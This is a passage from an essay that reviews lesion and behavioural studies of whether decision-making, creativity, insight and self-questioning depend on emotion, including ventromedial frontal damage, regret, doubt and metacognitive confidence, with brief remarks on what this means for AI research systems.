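Heims and colleagues found that people with pure autonomic failure were not impaired at the gambling game (*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, 2004). Pure autonomic failure is a disease of the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. When something alarming happens, people who have it sweat little, and their hearts don't race as other people's do. If bodily reactions guide good choices, these people should have played badly.

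Damasio's theory can explain this through the "as if" loop, in which the brain simulates bodily reactions without needing the body. The patients fell ill as adults, after decades of normal reactions, so their brains had many reactions to simulate. Some signals from the body might also still reach the brain through the vagus nerve or another route.

These answers can't be dismissed, but the more the theory relies on simulation, the harder it is to distinguish from the view that thinking needs valuation but not a bodily response. The disease also doesn't remove emotion, so the patients may still have felt uneasy about deck B. The result is evidence against the need for bodily feedback, which is only one part of emotion.

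### Flats and snacks

The gambling game involves learning, risk and memory, so a person can fail it for many reasons. Both sides in the dispute accept that people with damage to the upper lateral part of the frontal lobes also fail it, perhaps because they can't hold enough in mind. In a simpler test, people have all the information they need to make a choice.

Fellows came close to this in *Deciding how to decide* (2006), in which people chose a flat to rent. A board listed several flats with features such as rent and noise. Each piece of information was hidden until the person uncovered it, so Fellows could see what people looked at and in what order. Healthy people, and patients with frontal damage elsewhere, tended to compare the flats one feature at a time, uncovering all the rents, for example, and then all the noise levels. Patients with ventromedial damage tended to uncover everything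 about one flat before turning to the next.

Either way of searching can lead to a good flat. But looking at all the rents first makes sense only to someone who has already decided that rent matters most, while reading about one flat at a time doesn't require that decision. The patients may have been less sure how much each feature mattered to them, which would be a problem with valuation that arises before any final choice.

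Choices can also reveal inconsistent values directly. In *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts value maximization in humans* (2011), Camille and colleagues repeatedly asked people to choose between bundles of goods and looked for combinations of choices that no stable set of tastes could produce.

An invented case shows what such a combination looks like. A woman who likes both chocolate bars and cartons of juice, and always prefers more of either, makes two choices:

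| Choice | What she takes | What she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 bars and 1 juice | 2 bars and 3 juices |
| Tuesday | 2 bars and 2 juices | 5 bars and 1 juice |

Each choice is reasonable on its own. But on Tuesday she turns down a better bundle than the one she took on Monday, with one more bar, and takes a worse bundle than the one she rejected on Monday, with one less juice. However much she likes chocolate or juice, the two choices are inconsistent unless her tastes changed overnight.

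Everyone makes some choices like this, but Camille and colleagues found that people with ventromedial damage made more of them than healthy people or people with other frontal damage. The patients were not choosing at random, which agrees with the review by Messimeris and colleagues.

People in this experiment didn't have to unlearn anything, and none of them could lose money. They could see everything on offer, so poor knowledge can't explain the result. The most likely explanation is that the damage makes a person's estimates of value less steady, so the same bundle seems better at one moment than at another. Someone who likes chocolate may still enjoy it as much as before. The experiment doesn't show whether an unsteady feeling causes the unsteady estimate.

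### How intact was their intelligence?

Elliot's case seems to show that intelligence can survive the loss of good judgement, but this depends on what the tests measure. Standard intelligence tests give credit for vocabulary and general knowledge, which an adult learned years before his injury. Psychologists distinguish this knowledge from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (1995), Duncan, Burgess and Emslie described patients with frontal damage who still had high IQs on standard tests but did much worse on unfamiliar visual puzzles.

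Researchers can find out which brain areas such tests depend on by mapping injuries. They divide brain scans into thousands of tiny cubes. For each cube, they compare the test scores of people with damage there with those of everyone else. The map shows the cubes where damage goes with reliably lower scores.

*An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function revealed by lesion mapping* (Barbey and colleagues, 2012) mapped brain damage in American veterans who had received head wounds in Vietnam. Lower general intelligence was associated with damage to a network mainly in the left hemisphere, including parts of the frontal and parietal lobes and the fibres that connect them. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti and colleagues, 2023) used wordless visual puzzles and found that the right frontal lobe mattered most. The wordless tests may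 partly explain the difference, because the left hemisphere handles most language processing.

Neither map shows the ventromedial area as the main centre of intelligence. It is therefore not very surprising that a patient with damage only there can still score well, because the injury missed most of what the test depends on. Elliot's good scores are harder to explain, because he had also lost the use of much of his right frontal lobe. The maps describe what usually happens in a group, and individual patients can differ from them.

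The maps show which injuries lower scores on examiner-designed tests with right answers, so they also can't show that intelligence has nothing to do with emotion. In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), Roca and colleagues tried to find out what such scores leave out by giving patients with frontal damage a test of fluid intelligence and several tests of planning and control. The patients did badly at sorting cards and listing words, but no worse than expected from their lower fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence did not explain the deficit on some other tests, including one that required people to divide their time among several hotel chores and another that required them to notice when someone in a story had made a social blunder. Poor results on these tests seemed to go with damage near the front of the right frontal lobe.

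*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, 1991) had already shown how large this gap could be. Its three patients had frontal lobe damage from head injuries. All three did well on intelligence tests and passed most of the usual tests for frontal damage, but they were disorganised at home and at work.

Shallice and Burgess sent the patients to do errands in a shopping area. They had to buy a few ordinary things such as a loaf of bread, find out some facts, and be at a certain place at a set time. The rules included spending as little as possible and not going into a shop without buying something. Each errand was easy, and the patients understood the instructions. Yet they worked less efficiently than healthy people, broke more rules and left more errands undone.

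The patients had the same trouble indoors, in a test that gave people 15 minutes for six simple jobs, including arithmetic and naming pictures. That was too little time to finish them all, so the sensible plan was to do some of each. The patients tended to spend too long on one job and neglect others. They were free to switch, but no examiner told them when to move on, as one would in an intelligence test.

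Elliot did much the same at work when he spent all day reading one document instead of sorting a pile of them. The usual explanation for such errors doesn't involve emotion. Wood and Worthington describe Burgess's theory that the front-most part of the frontal lobes switches attention between the outside world and a person's own plans, which helps him juggle tasks or remember to do something later. Damage there could make an intelligent person unreliable even if his emotions were normal and he knew what he wanted.

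Elliot may therefore have failed at some tasks because he did not return to them, rather than because he had lost feeling or had difficulty comparing values. He might have known that sorting the pile mattered more than reading the document, and still not gone back to sorting. His injury was too large to tell how much of his trouble came from each cause.

### Which loss explains the bad choices?

The evidence only moderately favours a problem with valuation over a loss of feeling. The best evidence is that the patients choose inconsistently even when there is no danger to warn them about. The reordered card game also supports this view, since the patients could learn which decks were good. They seem to have trouble keeping an estimate of value steady and revising it when things change, which is a more specific problem than being unable to value anything.

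The main reason for caution is that the same injury usually both dulls a person's emotions and disturbs their choices. Nobody has yet clearly shown that one can happen without the other in people with ventromedial damage. If the healthy brain uses feelings to work out what things are worth, a loss of feeling could explain why these patients' values are unsteady. Bechara and colleagues would say their theory claims this.

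Emotion might also help at a different stage from the one Damasio emphasised. In *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol argue that bodily signals probably do little to help people think of options or weigh them. They suggest that the signals do more to make people notice that they face a decision, or to get them to act on it. This fits Damasio's patient with the diary, who had plenty of reasons but could not settle on an appointment.

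Research on animals gives some reason to expect that brain damage can affect bodily reactions and choices separately. Maia and McClelland cite a study in which damage to one part of the amygdala disturbed automatic reactions to a threat but not the control of chosen actions, and damage to another part did the reverse. They expected a similar division within the ventromedial cortex, where one route could lead to sweating and another to action. The most useful patient to study would have an injury small enough to cut only one of these routes. He might sweat before taking a card from deck B and take it anyway, or feel no warning and leave it alone. Either result would tell researchers more than another patient with injuries as large as Elliot's.

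## Creativity and insight after brain damage

Card games and shopping trips test whether patients can make choices and carry out plans, but not whether they can still think of anything new.

Creative work requires producing ideas, telling the good ones from the bad, and working on one until it yields a result. Losing any of these abilities to an injury would look much the same, because the patient would produce no new work. Researchers therefore need tests that measure each ability separately to find out which abilities a patient has lost.

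### Tyres, bridges and matchsticks

Most of the evidence comes from short tests of three kinds.

| Test | Example | A good answer | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | Think of unusual uses for a car tyre | One that few people give and judges find creative | Whether the idea would work |
| Remote associates | Find a word that connects "bridge", "social" and "to tie" | "Link" | Good answers that the examiner didn't expect |
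| Matchstick problems | Correct I = II + II by moving one match | I = III − II | How the person found the answer |

The alternative uses test is the most common test of creativity. In *Impaired creative cognition after surgery for an IDH-mutated glioma*, Bieth, Facque and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes per object to think of uses for a car tyre, a knife and a bottle. They counted each person's ideas, checked how often other people had given the same ones, and had five experts rate the best ideas for creativity. Nobody has to show that an idea works, so the experts might give a high rating to one that doesn't, such as using a tyre as a boat.

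The remote associates test is based on a 1960s theory that creative people have more flexible associations between words. "Bridge" makes most people think of "river", and someone who can't get past "river" won't reach "link". But the examiner knows the answer, so the test measures how well people find connections that someone else has already found.

Matchstick problems test insight because the solver usually has to see the equation in a new way. But someone could also solve one by trying each match in turn, so a correct answer doesn't prove insight.

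Like standard intelligence tests, all three can miss a loss of initiative, so someone with athymhormia might do well on them yet never have an idea at home.

### An injury that made a puzzle easier

Matchstick problems get harder as the solver has to give up more of what he learned at school, according to *Relaxing learned constraints through cathodal tDCS on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*. Correcting IV = III + III requires only a change to a number, since moving the first match of IV to the other side of the V gives VI = III + III. The problem in the table also requires a change to the plus sign. A harder one is:

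III = III + III

Most people try to change the numbers, because numbers are what usually vary in arithmetic, but that doesn't work. The solution is to turn the plus sign into an equals sign by laying its upright match flat, parallel to the other. This gives III = III = III, which is true, although few people would think of writing an equation with two equals signs.

Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues (2005), in *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?*, gave matchstick problems to 35 patients, each with damage to one area of the brain, and to 23 healthy people. Of the patients with damage to the lateral frontal cortex, 82% solved the hardest kind of problem, compared with 43% of the healthy people.

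The researchers had predicted this by combining two theories. Chris Frith had proposed that the lateral frontal cortex narrows the responses a person considers for a task. Günther Knoblich and colleagues had proposed that matchstick problems are hard because people apply the rules of ordinary arithmetic without noticing. If both are right, patients with lateral frontal damage should consider more moves, including the one that healthy people exclude without considering it.

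Habits can also block insight in healthy people. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* describes an experiment in which people solved 27 problems that all required the same kind of change to a Roman numeral, such as turning an X into a V. Afterwards, only 10% could solve a problem that required turning a plus sign into an equals sign.

The patients' advantage probably depends on matchstick answers being easy to check. Considering twice as many moves wastes only a few seconds on bad ones, because a solver can see at once whether an equation is true, whereas a chemist who considered twice as many compounds might waste years. Reverberi's result is good evidence that ordinary expectations can prevent an insight, but it doesn't show that people do better research without them.

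The improvement in problem solving also has little to do with emotion, because it followed damage to the lateral cortex. Patients with damage to the medial cortex, which is closer to the areas involved in emotion and valuation, had trouble solving the problems.

### Producing ideas

Early studies of frontal patients measured how much they produced. *Brenda Milner*, an article about the neuropsychologist's frontal-lobe research, describes a test of how many abstract doodles people could invent in five minutes. Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe drew few, and many of their doodles were similar. Some patients broke the rules by drawing recognisable things such as stick people. Damage to the left frontal lobe instead reduced the number of words patients could produce.

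After brain damage, people can produce a normal number of ideas but of lower quality. Bieth and colleagues tested people who had undergone surgery for a slow-growing brain tumour, usually in the frontal lobes. As a group, they scored normally on routine tests of language, memory and planning. In the alternative uses test, 26 patients had as many ideas as 26 healthy people, but experts rated the patients' best ideas an average of 2.60 out of 5, compared with 2.99 for the healthy group. The patients also gave more ordinary uses, such as keeping water in a bottle.

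Part of the difference might come from judging ideas rather than producing them, because each person chose which three ideas the experts would rate, and a patient could have left out an excellent one. But the researchers also checked how common all the ideas were, and poor choosing can't explain the difference they found. In the first two minutes, the patients' ideas were about as unusual as everyone else's. In the third, when the obvious uses had run out, the healthy people moved on to stranger ones and the patients didn't. The average idea from a healthy person in that minute had also been given by 0.72 people in the healthy group, compared with 2.06 for the average idea from a patient.

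The surgery may not be the only cause. About half of the 29 patients in the full study had received chemotherapy, and 21 were taking drugs to prevent seizures. The researchers also didn't report how much emotion the patients had lost, if any.

The location of the damage seems to matter a great deal. In *The origins of originality*, Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues (2011) found that patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex were the least original of those they tested. Damage on the left side, in the inferior frontal gyrus or where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, was associated with higher originality. The researchers suggested that language and other step-by-step processing on the left can interfere with original thought.

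*Two critical brain networks for generation and combination of remote associations* (Bendetowicz and colleagues, 2018) investigated what medial damage does. Twenty-nine patients with frontal damage took a remote associates test and then a simpler test of association. In the simpler test, the researchers said a word and asked for the first word that came to mind, then asked for an unusual association in a second round, according to Oxford University Press' *What are the critical brain networks for creativity?* "White" might lead to "black" in the first round and "marriage" in the second.

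Patients with damage to one spot in the right medial prefrontal cortex gave more common words in both rounds. They also did badly on remote associates, presumably because they rarely got far enough from the obvious words to find the answer. Patients with damage to a spot near the front of the left lateral cortex could think of unusual associations when asked, but they had trouble finding the one word that fitted all three clues.

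Bieth's group later found the same weakness in seven patients whose damage overlapped the left-hand spot. They solved about 6 of every 20 remote associates problems, while the other patients solved nearly 10. The seven showed no similar drop on the alternative uses test.

This is good evidence that people can have trouble combining ideas even when they can still produce them. The reverse is harder to show with these tests. The patients with right medial damage did poorly at both, so it is unknown whether they could have combined unusual ideas supplied by someone else.

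### Ideas after ventromedial or amygdala damage

The coordinates that Bieth and colleagues give for the right medial spot lie low on the inner side of the frontal lobe, in or very near the ventromedial area. If Byrnes is right that valuation determines which fragments of thought survive, damage there should affect ideas as they form, and the patients' ordinary associations are the kind of result we might expect. This also suggests that Elliot's solutions to the broken flower pot may have been more predictable than other people's, which his examiners could have missed.

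Bendetowicz and colleagues, however, think that the damage changed how word associations are organised, or disrupted the default mode network, a group of connected areas that is active when the mind wanders. Neither explanation would require a loss of valuation. The researchers also compared patients by where the damage was, not by how much emotion they had lost, so the result can't show that dulled emotion made anyone less original.

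Research on daydreaming supports the second explanation. Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues tested 42 people, nine of whom had ventromedial damage, to find out whether the area generates wandering thoughts or only makes people aware of them. As PsyPost's *Brain damage reveals how a specific region generates mind wandering* explains, patients who had lost awareness of their own thoughts should report fewer distractions of every kind, while patients who had stopped generating such thoughts should still notice outside distractions, such as a noise in the corridor. The researchers concluded that the area generates the thoughts.

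Studies of imagination after ventromedial damage have produced conflicting results. Verfaellie (2019) describes one in which patients told stories as detailed as those of healthy people. In another, by Bertossi and colleagues, patients had trouble imagining fictitious scenes and even more trouble imagining future events. The researchers wondered whether future events were harder because people use knowledge of themselves to imagine their own future. But in a follow-up, patients did equally badly whether they imagined events happening to themselves, to someone close or to someone distant.

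No study has given a full set of creativity tests to people with damage only in the ventromedial area and also measured their emotions. In the summary of their review, Schneider and Koenigs list problems with decisions, imagining the future, empathy and moral judgement after such damage, but do not mention creativity. There is also no well-known study of creativity after amygdala damage.

At least one patient has written a first-hand account. Daniel Böttger, a German who has worked as a neuroscientist, wrote on the blog Astral Codex Ten about losing his right amygdala in 2024, when surgeons removed a tumour the size of his fist. He has felt fear once in nearly two years, briefly, when he fell while learning to walk on stilts. Before his fifth operation, which he calculated had a 6% chance of killing him, he refused the usual sedative. To prove his mind was working, he composed eight lines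 of rhyming German verse and prepared to recite them to the anaesthetist.

Böttger says that his IQ rose by seven points, but he was waiting for a retest and notes that illness, depression and anxiety may have lowered the earlier score. Nobody has tested his creativity, so his poem is only weak evidence that a person can have ideas with very little fear. It doesn't show whether a person can have ideas without emotion, because he kept his left amygdala and reports a great deal of joy.

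### Judging ideas and building on them

An injury can make someone seem more creative if it damages whatever normally rejects ideas. Mayseless, Aharon-Peretz and Shamay-Tsoory, in *Unleashing creativity*, describe a person with no artistic experience who developed remarkable artistic ability after a bleed where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet. They propose that this region normally evaluates ideas and holds some back. Shamay-Tsoory's earlier study had linked damage in this region, among others, to higher originality.

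Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease*, place the brake elsewhere. They started from 36 brain-imaging studies of 857 healthy people doing creative tasks. Their results seemed inconsistent because drawing, writing and making music activate different brain areas. To find what these areas had in common, Kutsche and colleagues used scans of 1,000 people at rest to work out which other areas each set was connected to, meaning that their activity rose and fell together or in opposite directions. They then overlaid the 36 maps.

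In 86% of the studies, the brain areas involved in creative tasks had a negative connection to the right frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. Activity in those areas tends to rise when activity in the frontal pole falls. The researchers suggest that the frontal pole may suppress creativity, perhaps by monitoring and censoring ideas.

This predicts that damage to the frontal pole should make people more creative, or at least harm their creativity less than damage elsewhere does. Kutsche and colleagues checked the prediction against 56 patients whom Anna Abraham and colleagues had tested in 2012. Patients with lateral frontal damage did worst, and those with damage to the frontal pole did best. The frontal pole group even scored higher than healthy people on one of the tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore show that damage to the frontal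 pole does relatively little harm, but are only weak evidence that it might help.

The map is also a reason to be careful with claims about a creative area or a brake. In a standard brain, the spot that Kutsche's group identified is only about two and a half centimetres in front of the right medial spot where Bendetowicz's group found that damage makes associations more ordinary. Many injuries are larger than that, so a patient could easily lose part of both spots, and nobody could predict from these studies whether his ideas would improve.

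Rejecting fewer ideas doesn't help someone much if he can't develop the ones he has. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman (2000), in *Role of the right prefrontal cortex in ill-structured planning*, studied an experienced architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex. He still scored well on tests and had kept his professional knowledge. The researchers asked him to redesign their laboratory space, and gave the same task to an architect with no brain damage.

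The patient understood the task and made intelligent observations about it, but he couldn't get from analysing the problem to solving it. He started sketching two-thirds of the way through the session and produced three separate fragments. He didn't develop any of them or use his earlier observations in them, and he never reached the detailed design. The other architect moved from rough ideas to a finished plan in the usual way.

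Goel and Grafman's explanation is that early design requires vague ideas. An architect might draw a loose oval for a meeting area without deciding on its walls, so that she can move it, stretch it or merge it with the corridor. They think the right prefrontal cortex is necessary for keeping ideas vague and turning one into another. Most intelligence tests don't require this ability, because their problems are fully specified.

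The architect is probably the best example of someone who could pass tests but not do creative work, and his case is a reason not to rely on tests that ask people to list uses for a tyre. It gives little support to Damasio's argument about emotion, though, because Goel and Grafman describe a failure to transform ideas, and their explanation requires no loss of feeling. A research AI might therefore not need emotion to do the work he no longer could.

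### Wanting to make something

Some people start making art after a brain disease begins. Bruce Miller and colleagues drew attention to this in the 1990s with reports on patients with frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases in which the frontal and temporal lobes shrink. One form often makes people cold towards their families and indifferent to what others think of them. If such people really became more creative, that would be evidence against the view that creativity needs emotion.

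Visual creativity rarely emerges in people with frontotemporal dementia. *Prevalence, timing, and network localization of emergent visual creativity in frontotemporal dementia* (Adit Friedberg and colleagues, 2023) reports it in 17 of 689 patients, or about 2.5%. Healthy people also take up painting late in life, so the disease may not have caused all 17 cases. Most patients become less creative. *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* (de Souza, Guimarães and colleagues, 2014) reports that people with frontal damage, including damage from frontotemporal dementia, generally do badly on creativity tests.

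The review's findings are compatible with the existence of a few artists among the patients if the disease increases the urge to make pictures without improving the ability to have ideas. A patient may paint all day because she no longer cares about much else, or because she can no longer stop. Her family would reasonably call her creative because she paints so much, even if none of her paintings was original.

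The scientist Anne Adams is harder to explain in this way. *Unravelling Boléro* (Seeley et al., 2008) describes how she developed an intense drive to paint in the ten years before she began to lose her language. One of her paintings translates the score of Ravel's *Boléro* into a picture. Scans later showed severe damage to the language areas on the left side of her brain, but more tissue than usual in part of the right side at the back. Her work was inventive as well as plentiful. Her case also shows why "loss of emotion" is a bad description of these artists, since she seems to have cared about painting more than ever.

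Kutsche and colleagues compared the locations of damage in seven brain diseases. In the form of frontotemporal dementia that destroys the meanings of words, which doctors have linked to new artistic activity, 75% of the damaged locations were positively connected to the right frontal pole. In the form that makes speech halting, 68% were negatively connected to it, which should reduce creativity. However, the only clinical evidence for that reduction is one case report, and Adams's case counts against it because Adams also had halting speech.

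Drugs provide a better test of drive because doctors can change the dose. In Parkinson's disease, cells that produce dopamine die, and patients take drugs to replace or imitate it. A few begin to paint, write or sculpt for hours a day. Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues (2014), in *Dopamine and the biology of creativity*, followed eleven such patients who then had electrodes implanted to treat their symptoms, which allowed doctors to cut the drugs heavily. Only one of the eleven was still creative afterwards.

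The patients presumably still knew how to paint, and the simplest explanation is that the drugs had increased their wish to do it, as they sometimes increase the wish to gamble. But the operation and the electrodes might also have had effects. Dopamine may also affect the ideas themselves, since Sharon Faust-Socher and colleagues found in 2014 that patients on these drugs did better than healthy people on several creativity tests.

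Athymhormia is the opposite case, in which the wish disappears and much of the ability remains. Results from such patients on the alternative uses test would be useful, but the nearest evidence is from Abraham's study, where patients with damage to the basal ganglia seemed to be better than healthy people at ignoring a misleading example when inventing something. Her team had not chosen them for lost motivation, so the comparison is loose. Still, the result does not support the idea that damage in that region stops people from inventing things when asked.

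Leucotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes, dulled the emotions of thousands of people in the 1940s and 1950s, but it is difficult to learn much about creativity from their cases. Surgeons operated on people with severe mental illness, many of whom were doing no creative work beforehand, and the operation often reduced initiative as well as distress. If a painter stopped painting afterwards, she might have lost her ideas or just the motivation to act on them.

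### Does the "aha" feeling help?

Scientists often describe discovery as emotional. Melvin Shaw, an engineer, interviewed twelve researchers, apparently including himself, about what it was like to construct a mathematical model of something in nature (Shaw and Runco, 1994, *Creativity and Affect*). They felt anything from misery to delight while absorbed in a problem, only bad feelings when stuck, and only good ones when the answer came. Shaw concludes that people pay too little attention to emotion in science.

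These memories convincingly describe what discovery feels like, but they don't show whether the feelings contributed to the discovery. The pleasure of an insight could help someone find the answer, or it could be a reaction to having found it.

*Brain Activations and Functional Connectivity Patterns* describes a burst of positive emotion as a frequent but not universal part of insight. It defines insight mainly as a solution that arrives suddenly, often after a long period without progress, through steps the person can't describe.

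Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) tested whether people can feel an insight approaching. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, they asked people every 15 seconds to rate how close they felt to an answer, from cold to warm. People felt steadily warmer as they worked on ordinary algebra problems. On insight problems, they usually felt no warmer until they had the answer, so any feeling that guided them wasn't one they could report.

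Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, gave people word puzzles and asked after each correct answer whether it had come by insight. An area in the right temporal lobe was more active for insights, and a burst of fast electrical activity began there about a third of a second before people signalled that they had the answer. This is evidence that insight is a different way of solving a problem, not just ordinary reasoning with a more pleasant feeling at the end. But pressing a button takes about a third of a second, so the burst may be the moment when the answer becomes conscious, and is unlikely to be an emotion that helped to find it.

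The feeling might still help people judge afterwards which ideas to trust. Answers that come with an "aha" are more often right than answers people work out step by step, at least for short puzzles. But people can mistake an "aha" about one thing for a sign that something else is true. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, showed people factual claims with one word scrambled. People were more likely to believe a claim when solving its scrambled word gave them an "aha", even though solving the word was no evidence for the claim.

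The better evidence that emotion helps comes from studies of people's mood before they find an answer. Alice Isen and colleagues (1987) asked people to fix a candle to a wall using only the candle, some matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and use it as a shelf. People who had just watched a comedy solved the problem far more often than people who had watched a neutral film.

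Annette Bolte and colleagues (2003), in *Emotion and intuition*, studied the search for an answer more directly. They showed people sets of three words, some linked by a fourth word, and asked them to guess quickly whether each set had a link. People in a neutral mood guessed better than chance even when they couldn't name the linking word. People in a good mood did better still, while those in a bad mood did no better than chance.

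This is probably the most direct sign that emotion can affect how people find ideas, not only how they feel about them. It suggests that people have a faint sense of which direction is promising, and that their mood makes that sense more or less reliable. It doesn't show that they need a good mood, since people in a neutral mood also did better than chance. But people in a neutral mood still have emotions, so the experiment can't show how well the sense would work in someone who had none.

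## Whether good thinking needs self-questioning

People find out whether a promising idea is wrong partly by questioning themselves. They doubt their beliefs, regret choices, judge how sure they are and think about what they are like. Brain damage can weaken each of these activities, but different teams have studied them in different patients, so the combined results don't describe any single patient.

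### Believing an advertisement

Erik Asp and Daniel Tranel think that people believe whatever they understand, at least for a moment, and can doubt it only afterward. A shopper who reads that a suitcase is American believes it at first, and may then attach a mental tag marking it as false. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex supplies these tags, and its ventromedial part matters most for tagging ideas. They describe the tags as affective, much like Damasio's somatic markers.

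In *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2012) tested the theory by showing advertisements to 18 people with ventromedial damage, 21 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and 10 healthy people. The advertisements were based on real ones that the US Federal Trade Commission had ruled misleading. One promoted the "American Quality" of luggage that was made in Mexico and only inspected in Tennessee.

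Three of the six advertisements that counted toward the results ended with a disclaimer. For example, one promised pain relief without the side effects of ordinary painkillers, then warned that the product could cause nausea. Afterwards, without looking back at the advertisements, people rated whether they believed the misleading claims, from 1 (true) to 7 (false).

| Group | No disclaimer | Disclaimer | All six |
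|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 3.24 | 4.54 | 3.89 |
| Damage elsewhere | 4.86 | 5.64 | 5.25 |
| Healthy | 4.83 | 5.37 | 5.10 |

The ventromedial patients had an average IQ of about 108, and their memory and reading were similar to those of the other patients. Their injuries were larger, but the difference in belief remained after the researchers adjusted for injury size.

An average of 3.89 is close to the middle of the scale, so the patients as a group were less sceptical than other people but not completely taken in. Inconsistent answers could also pull an average towards the middle, but they can't easily explain the score of 3.24 for advertisements without a disclaimer, which is on the believing side. The patients' credulity also had little effect on what they said they would buy. All three groups thought they were unlikely to buy the products, and the ventromedial patients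 were not reliably more inclined to buy them than the patients with other injuries.

The experiment didn't measure emotion, so it leaves open whether doubt depends on a feeling. But it suggests that a person can keep a normal IQ while losing some ordinary scepticism. An intelligence test would probably miss this loss, because its questions are rarely designed to mislead.

Asp and colleagues add that such patients can be stubborn as well as gullible. They suggest that both faults come from a failure to compare ideas, such as a salesman's claim with what the patient already knows, or the patient's own beliefs with new evidence. Stubbornness would be a serious fault in a scientist, who might keep a theory after her own results had refuted it, but the advertisements tested only gullibility.

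### Missing out without minding

Messimeris and colleagues describe a gambling task in which patients felt no regret. The task comes from *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (2004), in which Camille, Coricelli and colleagues tested 18 healthy people and five patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes, including part of the ventromedial area.

Each player saw two wheels on a screen and chose one. Each wheel had two sectors, each marked with an amount to win or lose (50 or 200 French francs) and sized according to its probability. An arrow then spun, and the player rated her mood from −50 to 50. In some rounds she saw only the result of her own wheel, while in others she also saw what the other wheel would have paid.

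Losing 50 francs made healthy people very unhappy if the other wheel had won 200, but hardly bothered them if it had lost 200. Even a win of 50 could disappoint them when the other wheel had won more. The patients liked winning and disliked losing, but the other wheel's result did not affect their ratings, even though the experimenter checked before each rating that they had noticed it. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes felt regret much as healthy people did.

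The researchers then examined whether people tried to avoid regret when choosing. Suppose one wheel can win 50 or lose 200, and the other can win 200 or lose 50. Someone who picks the first could lose 200 while the second wins 200, leaving her 400 worse off than if she had picked the second. Someone who picks the second can end up at most 100 worse off, by losing 50 while the first wins 50. A person who wants to avoid regret therefore has a reason to pick the second wheel, besides any difference in expected value.

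Expected value influenced both groups about equally, but only the healthy people also clearly avoided regret. They gained about 367 francs on average, while the patients lost 110.

The patients chose mainly by expected value, which is normally sensible. It cost them money in this game because the experimenters had arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often than the other, so that players would have enough bad results to regret. The result is therefore weak evidence that regret makes people choose better.

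A fairer comparison is between the two kinds of round. Healthy people earned about 297 francs when they could see both wheels and 69 when they could see only their own, whereas the patients earned about the same either way. The healthy players apparently learned from seeing the result of the choice they had not made. It is uncertain which damage removes this ability, because there were only five patients and later studies implicate the neighbouring ventrolateral region.

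A program could learn the same lesson without any unpleasant feeling by adjusting its estimate for the unchosen wheel, much as the proof-searching program adjusted its values.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

How confident people are is different from how well their confidence tracks whether they are right. Two students might each get 66 of 100 questions right. One rates her confidence at 5 out of 6 whenever she is right and 3 whenever she is wrong. The other gives 4.3 every time. Their average confidence is almost the same, but only she can tell from her ratings which answers to recheck. If each has time to recheck 34 answers, she will find all 34 mistakes, while he has to pick at random and will find about 12.

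*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) tested this ability in seven patients with damage near the front of the prefrontal cortex, 11 with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. In one task, people saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and said which had more dots. In the other, they studied a list of 50 words, then picked the word they had seen from each of a series of pairs. They gave 200 answers in each task and rated their confidence after each one.

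The researchers scored how well each person's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. They adjusted the score for accuracy, so 1 is ideal at any level of accuracy and being better at the task doesn't by itself raise the score.

| Group | Dots answered correctly | Confidence score, dots | Confidence score, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage near the front | 65.9% | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 65.6% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
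| Healthy | 64.6% | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The computer adjusted the difficulty of the dots task to keep everyone's accuracy similar, and the patients didn't need an easier version than healthy people did. They were also about as confident on average as healthy people. They could see which circle had more dots, but they had more trouble telling when they had got it wrong. On the word task, their confidence was as accurate as anyone's.

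This is a single dissociation in seven people, several of whom had injuries extending well beyond the front of the brain. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that judging one's perception may be harder than judging one's memory, but they think this is unlikely because both tasks asked for the same kind of rating. If they are right, people don't have one general ability to assess themselves, and someone can judge his memory well but his eyesight poorly.

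The ventromedial area seems to matter less for this kind of confidence. The review *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* describes a study by Schnyer and colleagues of people with damage on the right side of that area. They were worse at predicting whether they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall, but they could still judge their confidence in the answers they gave. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) similarly reports that macaques' judgements of their own memory depend on the upper lateral part of the prefrontal cortex and not on the part above the eye sockets.

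### Thinking less about oneself

People remember information about themselves better than information about others, an advantage psychologists call the self-reference effect. Someone who has just considered whether she is punctual is more likely to remember the word "punctual" than if she had considered whether a colleague was. Philippi, Duff and colleagues (2012), in *Medial PFC Damage Abolishes the Self-reference Effect*, found that people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex lacked this advantage.

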